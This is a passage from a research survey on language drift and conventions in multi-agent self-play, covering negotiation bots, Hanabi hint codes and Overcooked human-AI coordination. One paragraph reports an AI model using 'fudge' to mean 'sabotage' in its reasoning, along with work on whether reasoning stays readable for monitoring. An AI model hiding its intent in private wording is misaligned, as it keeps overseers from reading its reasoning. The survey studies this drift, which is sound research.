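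In both experiments, the constraints that preserved English also improved the German. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help by leaving the agents fewer possible languages to search. But a heavy enough constraint can make the German worse. When Lu and colleagues gave the human translations five times the weight, the English score rose to 30.84 but the German score fell to 24.64.

Seeded iterated learning does not keep word meanings permanently stable. Each student starts from the previous one, because resetting it to the original model soon stopped the German from improving. Drift returned as soon as the researchers stopped the cycle and kept training for success. The method also handled rare words badly, producing "a man that the datawall of the datad" for a man climbing a rock wall. A follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal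 and colleagues, 2020), reports that training with human data mixed in can collapse late, while seeded iterated learning ends with a poorer fit to human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

### Giving one listener several tasks

Jacob and colleagues changed the tasks instead. They added a second speaker to their small game. For this speaker, a triangle calls for blue and a square for red, and both speakers share one listener. If the speakers start out the same, their mistakes pull the listener in opposite directions and cancel out. Each speaker then adapts to the listener, and they prove that a listener who starts out mostly following English continues to do so. The proof covers only these very simple agents.

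They also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one agent, the instructor, gives instructions such as "attack with dragon" and another, the listener, controls an army. The instructor could choose only from 500 common human instructions, so its grammar could not drift, but the meanings of the instructions could. Training on the original game raised the win rate from 30.3 to 65.7 percent. Sharing a listener across three versions of the game raised the win rate to 76.5 percent.

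The researchers then paired each trained listener with an instructor that had only imitated people. The listener trained on one game won 48.4 percent of the time, and the one trained on three won 60.7 percent. Training on varied tasks reduced drift but did not remove it. The meaning of "swordman" drifted especially far towards "spearman", because spearmen are slightly stronger and a listener that confuses the two wins more often. Training on several tasks does little to prevent a change of meaning that helps the listener win in all of them.

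### Separating the plan from the wording

Another way to protect the language is to use reinforcement learning only for choosing moves, not for wording them. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) splits a bargaining agent into three parts. The first reduces each incoming message to a simple move, such as "propose, price 150". The second, the only one that learns from reward, chooses a move in reply. The third expresses that move by adapting a sentence from human dialogues.

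They compared this design with ordinary word-by-word training on the Facebook task and on haggling over goods from Craigslist, a classified-ads site. People chatted with an agent, then rated how reasonably human its behaviour was from 1 to 5. On the Facebook task, the word-by-word agent trained to maximize its own points scored 1.7 and often repeated sentences such as "i need the ball". The agent that learned only moves scored 2.8. Both had practised with a frozen imitation of a person, but without the regular updates on human dialogue that the Facebook team used. Freezing the partner was therefore not enough to keep the language varied.

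The agent wrote readable sentences but was still a poor negotiating partner. It refused to compromise and reached a deal with people only 38 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a version that imitated human moves. He and colleagues attribute this to its practice partner, which often gave in after a few turns. When they gave the imitating version hand-written rules for making small concessions, it reached a deal 72 percent of the time and its rating rose from 3.2 to 4.2.

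### The KL penalty and its limits

Developers who train large language models by reinforcement learning often use a penalty like the one in human-regularized self-play. A frozen copy of the model from before this training, called the reference model, serves as the anchor policy, and the reward for a response y to a prompt x becomes

reward(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log term over the model's own responses is the KL divergence from the reference model. When β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points for a response that is ten times more probable under π than under π_ref. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains a model on queries and answers that the model writes itself, and includes a KL term of this kind.

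Lazaridou and colleagues tested a KL penalty in their picture game. People understood the reward-trained speaker 62 percent of the time without the penalty and 69 percent with it, compared with 78 percent for the original captioning model. The penalty restored most of the grammar. In one example, the speaker repeated "camping" without the penalty and produced "mike is sitting on the tent" with it, which is fluent but gets Mike's location wrong.

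Words can change meaning even when a speaker's word probabilities stay close to the reference model's. Suppose a speaker must say whether an object is on the left or the right, and each is equally common. If the reference model isn't given the picture, it assigns both words a probability of one half. A speaker that always says the correct word has a divergence of about 0.69, and so does one that always says the wrong word, so the penalty doesn't favour the correct meaning. If the reference model is given the picture and picks the correct word nine times in ten, a speaker that reverses those odds has a divergence of about 1.76. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.18 points, so the swap can still happen if it raises the reward by more than that. The penalty also applies only to the speaker's words, so it does not stop a listener from reading something extra into "Mike has a hat".

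The penalty can even make drift worse. Minimizing this divergence rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, but it also rewards randomness in word choice. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a penalty based on a model of English captions gave worse English and worse German than no penalty. When they removed the part that rewards randomness, both were better than with no penalty, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

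Language can also drift when a model writes out its reasoning before answering and only the answer earns a reward. The model is both writer and reader, so its notes need to make sense only to itself. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove that rewarding only the answer sets no upper limit on drift. They also found that separate training runs from the same model developed different language habits. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its reasoning. The paper proposes testing whether agents apply a term to the same events before they rely on it, but this test would miss departures from human usage that both agents share, such as calling a child a "punk".

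Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. This is weaker than their conclusion that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. This measure is the KL divergence in the other direction, from human text to the model, which becomes infinite if the model never writes something that people sometimes write. If people get a question wrong one time in ten, a model that never gets it wrong has drifted infinitely far, even if it reasons in perfect English.

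Whether readable reasoning substantially reduces performance is therefore an empirical question. In one case the paper cites, a penalty for mixing languages made the DeepSeek-R1-Zero model easier to read but less accurate. The translation experiments did not show this tradeoff.

### Language models that bargain with themselves

Modern language models start self-play with far better English than the 2017 bots did. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the Facebook game against itself. In each of ten rounds, it played 500 games and was then trained on the dialogues that scored above average. They also made a cooperative version, in which each player receives the sum of both players' points. They tested the models in 1,175 dialogues with people.

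In the original game, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. In the cooperative version, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play. With people, it rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6, then began to fall before the last round. The language stayed readable enough for people to reach a deal in 76.5 percent of the original games, although the dialogues became less varied.

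Most of this improvement came from learning the basics of the game. Before training, the model reached a valid deal with itself in only 6.8 percent of games, and it often invented objects or broke the rules for making proposals. Liao and colleagues found little sign that training had taught it negotiating tactics. Some of the gain also didn't carry over to games with people. After training, the cooperative model reached a deal with its copy in 91 percent of games but with people in only 64 percent. The researchers attribute part of this gap to human error.

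A model trained on 300 successful human games, without self-play, scored 4.8 with people, about the same as the 4.9 from self-play alone. Training on the human games and then on two rounds of self-play raised the score to 5.7. Self-play can therefore replace some human examples of a particular task, at least for a model that has already learned English from human text.

When each player's reward was their own points minus the other's, training did not improve the models' performance against GPT-4, and in early trials the models routinely failed to reach deals with people. This is consistent with the theory of zero-sum games. A failed negotiation gives both players zero, so an agent that refuses every deal can never lose, even though it is useless to people who want to reach an agreement.

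More recent studies extend the training but offer less evidence about people. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) trains Qwen3 models on games that include trading five kinds of resources, and tests them against other models, including a Google Gemini 2.0 model. *IB-RL* (2026) trains two separate models with conflicting goals against each other, so neither practises only with a fixed partner. A stronger or more varied opponent may prevent the stubbornness of earlier agents, but an agent can learn to exploit habits that language models share and people lack.

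Language changes may be subtler than those of 2017. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses about how agents' messages change during training, including more formal non-aggression pacts, more explicit exchanges of favours and more use of foreign languages. A person could read all of these but might not respond to a formal pact as another trained agent would.

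In *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026), agents practise persuasion and bargaining with simulated users, and an automatic judge decides whether each user's reply is rational. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 91.2 percent of replies in 100 persuasion dialogues, which supports its ratings. The agents did not negotiate with people, and the paper leaves tests with real users to future work.

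## Hanabi hint codes that human teammates cannot read

Agents can also develop private codes without exchanging sentences. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players may communicate only through a small set of fixed hints. Agents trained from scratch by self-play learn to use these hints very well with copies of themselves, but other partners, including people, often misread the hints. This is not drift in the strict sense, because the agents never learned human conventions in the first place.

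### The rules

Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Two to five players work together to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Every card they add scores a point, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they can see everyone's cards except their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens and uses one for each hint. It regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses that card and one of its three lives. When the third life is gone, the game ends and the team scores zero under the published rules, although some researchers count the cards it had already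 played.

Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell players the colour and number of all 25 cards they need to play. Good players therefore also consider why a teammate chose a particular hint.

### One hint with two meanings

*Intro to Referential Sieve*, a guide to one system of hints, gives an example from the first turn of a two-player game, when only 1s can be played. From left to right, Bob holds a blue 1, a red 3, a yellow 2, a green 4 and another yellow 2. Alice tells him that his second card is red.

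Taken literally, this hint gives Bob no good reason to play any card. He can see Alice's hand, which contains one red card and no 1s. Nine red cards remain unseen, three of them 1s, so his red card is playable with probability one third. There are also 36 unseen cards of other colours, 12 of them 1s, so his leftmost card is playable with the same probability. Playing either card would lose a life two times in three.

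In Referential Sieve, a colour hint means "play the card to the left of the one I pointed out". Bob plays his leftmost card, the blue 1, and the team scores. But if Bob follows H-Group's *Single Card Focus*, written by an online community of Hanabi players, the same hint means that the red card itself is playable. He plays the red 3, and the team loses a life and one of the only two red 3s in the deck, even though Alice and Bob each followed a sensible code correctly.

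### Conventions that people write down

People avoid such accidents by agreeing on a code first. H-Group, which started in 2016, publishes a long list of conventions that its members "all agree upon at the beginning of the game". Its *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour to read, compares playing without a shared understanding of the basic hints to running around a dark room with flailing arms to find each other. Under the guide's conventions, a player who discards should choose the oldest card without a hint. A hint either marks a card as playable or protects it from being discarded. When a hint touches several cards, its message is about only one of them.

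More advanced conventions come in levels. According to H-Group's *Learning Path*, newer players should announce their level before a game, and everyone should then use only the conventions up to that level. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls that Chen's games were mostly guesswork and rarely perfect until H-Group's system removed most of the guessing.

Other groups use other codes. In the forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play* on the gaming site Board Game Arena, one player warns that the site's regulars mostly follow a different system that overlaps with H-Group's, and that newcomers who learned H-Group's rules will be corrected. Referential Sieve, which a player called timotree invented in 2021, reverses the discard rule, so players discard their newest card first. According to its guide, players can usually get a perfect score with the basic rules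 alone. All of these systems are conventions in Lewis's sense.

Human play is only partly arbitrary, however. Bard and colleagues observe that complete beginners start hinting at playable cards in their first game, and confidently play cards that a hint has only partly identified. The beginners assume that a teammate would not use a scarce hint without a reason. The written systems add agreed details to this shared reasoning, such as which of two red cards a hint refers to.

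Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much people rely on meaning beyond the literal content of hints. They examined 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on the website where H-Group's community plays. For each play, they calculated the probability of losing a life from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. People lost a life 26 percentage points less often than these probabilities predicted. Some of that gap would appear without any special code, because people tend to hint at playable cards.

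The clearest sign of a taught convention came when a player received a colour hint about one card and immediately played a different card that had received no hints. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, such plays should have failed 69.6 percent of the time, but they failed only 5.7 percent. They match a move that the community calls a finesse, in which a hint about one card signals a teammate to play a different one from an agreed position. Agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that starts from the literal meaning of hints, rarely made this play. Yet the most advanced of these agents averaged 24.16 points when playing with copies of itself, against 18.52 in the human games, so using conventions more does not mean playing better.

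A human newcomer can therefore join a group of strangers after an hour's reading. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination leaves out this kind of prior agreement.

### How self-play settles on a code

Agents in self-play can develop a hint code from chance patterns, without a guide to follow. Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to give red hints slightly more often when its partner's fourth card is useless. The partner then scores slightly better by discarding its fourth card after a red hint. Once the partner does this, the first agent gains by giving red hints only in those situations. Each change reinforces the other until a red hint means "discard your fourth card".

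Two self-play runs could just as easily give the same meaning to different colours because, as Hu and colleagues note, swapping the colours throughout the deck leaves the game unchanged. If a code uses each of the five colours to point to a different card position out of five, there are 120 equally good ways to match them. Two runs choosing at random would agree on the meaning of only one colour on average.

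Once agents share a code, it is hard to replace through training, even with a better one. Bard and colleagues explain that the value of a hint depends on the whole code, including what the agent would have hinted in other situations. An agent that tries a new meaning while its partner still uses the old one will usually lose points. Ordinary exploration varies one action at a time, so training discourages the new meaning even if both agents would gain by adopting it together. In one set of 50 two-player training runs, about a third became stuck below 15 points.

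The highest-scoring codes also don't have to resemble anything people do. HatBot, a hand-written program, treats a hint as a number. In a five-player game everyone holds four cards, so each player has eight possible actions (playing or discarding any of the four), numbered from 0 to 7. The player giving the hint picks the best action for each of the four teammates, adds up the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. If the actions are 3, 5, 1 and 6, the total is 15 and the remainder is 7. There are also eight kinds of hint, since a hint can go to any of the four teammates and name a colour or a number, so the choice of hint can convey the 7. The teammate whose action is 5 can see everyone else's cards, works out that the other three actions add up to 10, which leaves a remainder of 2, and subtracts 2 from 7 to get 5.

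With this code, four players can each learn what to do from one hint, and it hardly matters which cards the hint literally describes. A program based on a related code averaged 24.83 points in four-player games, while one that used human-style conventions averaged 21.78.

### Strong with copies, lost with strangers

Bard and colleagues proposed two Hanabi tests for AI agents, one played with copies of themselves and the other with unfamiliar teammates. Their main learning agent, ACHA, trained for 20 billion turns. Its best run averaged 22.73 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, close to the 22.99 averaged by SmartBot, the best hand-written program they tested with two players.

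The researchers then paired ten separately trained ACHA agents with each other for 1,000 games per pair. Each agent scored at least 20 with copies of itself, but scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored almost nothing with any of them. This happened because the agents had learned different codes. One used colour hints to mean that its partner could probably discard its fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, so these scores are lower than a count of cards played would be, but a team that keeps losing all its lives is clearly not communicating.

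Hu and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger agent called SAD, which averaged 23.97 points with copies of itself and 2.52 with separately trained versions. In one case, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner treated it as "play your second card".

By contrast, separate runs of Rainbow, a second learning agent in the Hanabi Challenge, all settled on nearly the same code. A number hint typically meant that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which left it few possible strategies. Rainbow agents from different runs could therefore probably have played well together, but a person told "these are your 3s" would still not know to play the newest card.

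Self-play agents can score well with agents from other training runs and still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues tested an agent that scored 23.99 with copies of itself and 20.99 with agents from training runs that differed only in their random seed. They had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each play one game with it. These teams averaged 9.15 points, even counting the cards played before a loss, and lost all three lives in 85 percent of games.

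### Team scores and people's preferences

People may score well with an agent and still prefer not to play with it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, compared SmartBot with an agent trained by Other-Play, a form of self-play meant to discourage arbitrary codes. They expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and be the more popular teammate.

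The 29 adult participants each played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and did not reveal which agent was which. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two at the end. Nineteen of them rated their experience above 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.709), but participants preferred playing with SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and felt that they and the agent understood each other better. They also judged it the better Hanabi player. Only the answers about mental effort did not clearly favor either agent, and comments suggest that the learned agent sometimes took little effort because people had given up on it. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

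Some participants preferred the agent they had scored lower with. Three people reached 24 points in at least one game with the learned agent. Their three-game totals were 57, 68 and 70 with that agent and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

Experts rated the learned agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that people "consistently hated" playing with the learned agent, but novices' ratings after each game were similar for the two agents. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts suffer more because they rely on recognising familiar situations, which they cannot do with an unpredictable partner.

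The study is better evidence about preferences than about scores. Each person compared both agents directly, and the preferences remained significant after the researchers corrected for asking several questions. But the 29 people played only 174 scored games in total, with decks of varying difficulty, so the study could have missed a modest difference in scores and does not show that the two agents were equally effective. It also tested only one agent of each kind, so it cannot show that people dislike learned agents in general.

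A larger study has since found learned agents that people like. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played with two of eight agents and rated them as teammates. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings. The paper presents this as support for the 2021 result, but the earlier participants had clearly preferred SmartBot. The new study drew most of its participants from a broader pool, which may have contained fewer experts, the group that had been so critical in the earlier study.

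The participants earned an extra dollar for every point they averaged, so they had a reason to value a high-scoring partner. But the correlation between a team's score and the rating of its agent was only 0.35. Excluding an agent that moved at random lowered it to 0.20, which means that score accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. With the same exclusion, the correlation between an agent's rating and its average score with unrelated programs was 0.05. A designer who wants people to keep working with an agent therefore has to measure their willingness separately.

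People lose patience with unreadable codes, but also with mistakes that an agent could avoid without knowing human conventions. Participants in the 2025 study could press a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable.

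## Overcooked agents trained with a model of a human partner

Carroll and colleagues built a cooking game based on the video game *Overcooked* to test whether an agent does better after training with a model that imitates a person. Players can see the full state of the game, unlike in Hanabi, yet agents trained by self-play still work badly with people. The game has since become a standard test of cooperation. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use it to study zero-shot coordination.

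### The kitchen

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Every soup they serve earns the team 20 points, whoever did the work. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with the object in front of them, for example by picking up an onion. Carroll and colleagues scored agents over 400 timesteps in five layouts:

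- Cramped Room is a small shared space where the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one cook in a better position to fill the pots and the other in a better position to serve.
- Coordination Ring has a single loop of free squares, so two cooks who meet head-on cannot pass.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can make and serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit is a larger loop around a central counter, and passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them around.

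### A collision in the ring

Suppose an agent has practised in Coordination Ring only with copies of itself, all walking clockwise. It has just put an onion in a pot at the top right and is walking down the right-hand side to fetch another. A person has picked up an onion at the bottom left and is coming up the same side. The rules don't let cooks swap places, so both stop. In training, the cook ahead was always walking in the same direction and soon moved on, so the agent keeps trying to go forward. The person has to turn around and carry the onion the long way.

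Carroll and colleagues saw that their self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction in any given part of the task, while people had no such preference. The agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In the Asymmetric Advantages layout, the self-play agents used only the top pot. They would wait for a person to serve soup from it while the person was busy filling the bottom one.

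### Making a practice partner from recordings

To build their human model, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of Mechanical Turk workers playing together. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone. This left 12 to 17 games per layout, each about 1,200 timesteps long.

The researchers split the games for each layout into two halves and trained a clone on each half by behavioural cloning. One clone served as a practice partner during training, and the other as the human proxy for testing. Both clones received 64 hand-picked facts, such as the distance to the nearest onion, instead of the raw grid, because there were too few games to learn from the grid directly. In the first three layouts, most clones scored about as well with their own copies as an average person did with another person. The clones did much worse in Forced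 Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an agent alongside the first clone, whose policy stayed fixed. The agent was therefore learning a best response to the clone and did not have to imitate people itself. No live person took part in its training.

The researchers compared this clone-trained agent with two agents that used no human data. One learned by ordinary self-play, and the other by population-based training, in which three agents practised with each other and the researchers regularly replaced the worst with an altered copy of the best.

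### Scores with the proxy and with people

The two agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with agents like themselves and far worse with the human proxy. They struggled even to match the score of a clone paired with the proxy, while the clone-trained agent did much better. The researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy to check whether the proxy played too badly for any partner to score well. This agent scored far higher with the proxy than the self-play agents did, so the proxy's mistakes could not fully explain the self-play agents' low scores.

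Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its average advantage across layouts was statistically significant against both self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01).

The agent trained with a human model did best in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, where teams of a person and the agent outscored pairs of people. In the other starting position, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. Its advantage was smaller in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, which the researchers attribute to the poor clones in those layouts.

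The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the proxy. The researchers suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which the proxy could not do. The participants knew they were playing with AI, and many spent their time testing it or getting in its way. The researchers left out 41 games because the person was uncooperative, did nothing or stopped early. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

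### Why a weak clone can teach more than a strong copy

A practice partner is useful if it does the things the agent will later have to deal with, even if it does them badly. Suppose people in the ring walk each way half the time. A skilled copy of the agent always walks clockwise, so the best response is to walk clockwise without checking which way the partner is going, which always works with the copy but only half the time with people. A clone also walks each way half the time, though it stands idle for a third of its moves. The best response to the clone is to see which way it is going and follow. The agent scores lower in training because the clone is slow, but it learns to give way to its partner.

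The clone-trained agent behaved much like this. It tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to collect a soup. It also used both pots in Asymmetric Advantages, depending on the situation. When Carroll and colleagues used each policy to predict what people did in the recorded games with agents, the clones were much more accurate than the self-play policies.

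The clone gave the agent, among other things, a realistic idea of human speed. The researchers also tested a planning program that worked out a nearly perfect joint plan, took the first step and then planned again after seeing what its partner did. It could choose a sensible action in any situation, but it scored much lower when paired with the proxy, largely because its plans assumed that its partner would move without delay. An agent has to allow for people's slowness, even though nobody would choose it as a way to coordinate and so it isn't a convention.

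### Where the clone goes wrong

Behavioural cloning is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that its errors can compound. One odd move puts the clone in a less familiar situation, which makes the next move more likely to be odd. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes walked into each other endlessly, so the researchers made them take a random action after three timesteps in the same position.

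Agents trained by reinforcement learning learn to exploit whatever their practice partner does, including its errors. For example, an agent could learn to stand still in front of a blocked clone until a random action moves the clone out of the way, but a person might wait for the agent to move. In most layouts, agents trained with a competent clone from the beginning never learned to cook well, because they could let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore began training with self-play and gradually switched to the clone.

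A clone also doesn't learn during a game, so an agent trained with it cannot discover that people will adjust to the agent's habits. One solution Carroll and colleagues propose is to record people playing with the latest agent, retrain the clone on those games and repeat. This would bring live people into the training process, although the agent would still practise only with the clone.

Knott and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by placing agents in situations where the right action was obvious. In one test, the partner stands still, so the agent should take over the partner's jobs. In another, the partner is carrying a soup and won't step aside, so the agent should move out of the way. None of the agents they trained with models of people passed more than 65 percent of the tests. A hand-written planning program passed 86 percent of the tests of unusual kitchen situations and 95 percent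 of those that required responding to the partner's actions.

### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

The clone may have helped by teaching the agent human conventions, but Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. Their clones acted more randomly than a self-play agent would, so they may have helped only by putting the agent in a wider range of situations. The researchers thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training should also have added variety and did not help. However, a population of three agents that learn together may not add much variety.

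Gessler and colleagues tested the second explanation using only self-play agents. They trained ten agents per layout and had every pair play together at intervals during training. They saved every tenth moment of these games as a starting point for further self-play. An agent might therefore begin with onions and dishes in places where it would never have left them itself, but its partner was still a copy of itself.

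The table gives the average scores before and after this change, both with copies and in cross-play with separately trained agents.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play: with copies | Ordinary self-play: cross-play | Varied starts: with copies | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
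| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two layouts had no real problem to fix. In the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply without any human data, and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in these kitchens is coping with unfamiliar situations, which makes the kitchens a poor test of coordination.

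The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between playing with copies and with other agents fell from 61 points to 8. In Coordination Ring, where agents can choose between two equally good directions, it fell from 118 to 71, so more than half of it remained. Zhang and colleagues found that when holding an onion in the bottom-left corner of that layout, some agents preferred to set off clockwise and others counterclockwise, even after practising in a wide range of kitchens. Varied experience had not removed the habit, though this doesn't prove that the agents would fail together, since an agent with a preferred direction can still learn to give way.

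The two causes are also hard to separate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes an agent that expects its partner to bring onions from the right and may not react properly if a person brings them from the left. The agent and the person have different conventions, but the agent fails because it has never seen onions arrive from the left. If it had, it could probably have handled either direction. Different conventions cause lasting problems only when the agent cannot tell what its partner is doing in time to respond.

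Gessler and colleagues' experiment paired agents with other agents, so it does not show how much of the failure with people would disappear. The ordinary self-play agents had no cross-play problem in Cramped Room. But when the researchers tried Carroll and colleagues' agents through an online demonstration, a person could make them useless in that kitchen by leaving dishes on several counters. The agents would stand in a corner or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. The clone-trained agent had this weakness too, so practice with an imitation of ordinary human play had not prepared it for an unusual kitchen.

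### Kitchens with hidden recipes

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 as a harder test of coordination, in which one cook knows something that the other needs. The game picks a recipe at random and displays it on a block in the kitchen. In their experiments, cooks could see only two squares in each direction, and the layouts kept one cook away from the display. A correct soup earned 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. With two possible recipes, a cook who alternated between them would average zero, so the cooks had to share the information.

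The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a more complex version. They differ in how the second cook can find out the recipe:

- In Grounded Coordination, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but pressing it costs points. The meaning of the display is clear without any agreement. Self-play agents save the cost by inventing a signal, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter.
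- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but the game tells the cooks when a delivery was correct. New partners can try a signal, see whether the soup was right and settle on a meaning as they play.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed cook can start making the soup, and the other has to work out the recipe from the ingredients going into the pot.

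Varied starting points helped much less in these kitchens. Agents trained with them scored between 137 and 192 when paired with copies of themselves. The table shows average cross-play scores.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | −81 | −55 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, wide | −30 | −12 |
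| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 |

A negative score means the cooks lost more points than they earned, mostly by serving the wrong soup. Experience with many situations doesn't help a cook who has learned the opposite meaning for an onion on the middle counter. The largest improvement came in the simple Demo Cook layout, where the partner's cooking itself reveals the recipe. No method the researchers tried closed the gap, including fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with many simulated partners.

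Recordings of human play might not solve the problem either. Two people who have never played together have no established rule for what an onion on the middle counter means. Recordings could show an agent how people agree on a rule, but the agent would still have to work out the meaning with each new partner.

### What a score with a human proxy measures

Most of the evidence in favour of clone-trained agents comes from tests with another clone. Carroll and colleagues trained their two clones on different games, but the players came from the same pool of workers, and both clones used the same 64 facts and the same rule for getting unstuck. The clones probably made many of the same mistakes, so an agent that had learned to exploit one could exploit the other. The researchers acknowledge that the training clone was probably more like the test clone than like a real person.

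In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) show that testing agents with a human proxy can be misleading. They compared a clone-trained agent with a newer one that practised with varied partners produced by a generative model. They trained this model on simulated players, then adjusted it using human recordings. In Counter Circuit, the newer agent did no better than the clone-trained agent with a held-out human proxy. But when 80 people played with the agents, the newer agent averaged 91.1 points and the clone-trained agent averaged 53.5. Much of the gain probably came from the simulated players, because an agent whose generative model had learned from human recordings alone averaged only 59.7.

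Knott and colleagues found a similar effect in a test with 20 simulated partners, half of them clones and half hand-designed models of human planning. An agent trained with the same mixture scored much better than one trained only with clones, but the two did about equally well on tests of unusual situations. The researchers suspect that the first agent scored better because its practice partners resembled its test partners. Conversely, starting training games from varied moments in human play helped agents in unusual situations but did not raise their scores with the simulated partners, so a designer who looked only at those scores would have dropped a useful method.

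A poor proxy for a human partner may not test cooperation at all. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, a 2024 paper on agents that adapt to weaker partners, reports that clones trained on the small set of human games stay in one place most of the time. In a kitchen where one cook can do every task, an agent can score well with such a partner by working alone and walking around it. The paper also warns that versions of Overcooked differ greatly in difficulty, which makes scores from separate studies hard to compare.

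Proxies also leave out preferences that the recordings don't contain. A proxy cloned from onion-only games, for example, can't reveal how an agent would treat a partner who dislikes onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes such a partner, who picks up only tomatoes in a kitchen that has both ingredients. An agent trained with simulated partners added onions to this person's soup anyway, which made it worthless.

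Tests with live people avoid these errors but have their own problems. People learn as they play, and Liang and colleagues' participants scored higher in later games. People can also hide an agent's faults by doing the work themselves, so the researchers collected ratings as well as scores. Which agent does better also depends on the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, people scored less with the clone-trained agent than with the best agent from earlier methods that use only simulated partners (53.5 against 76.2). In a harder version with two kinds of soup, they scored more with the clone-trained agent (85.3 against 64.0), but an agent that practised with a generative model of the same simulated partners reached 88.3 without any human data.

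## Self-play tied to human play in Diplomacy

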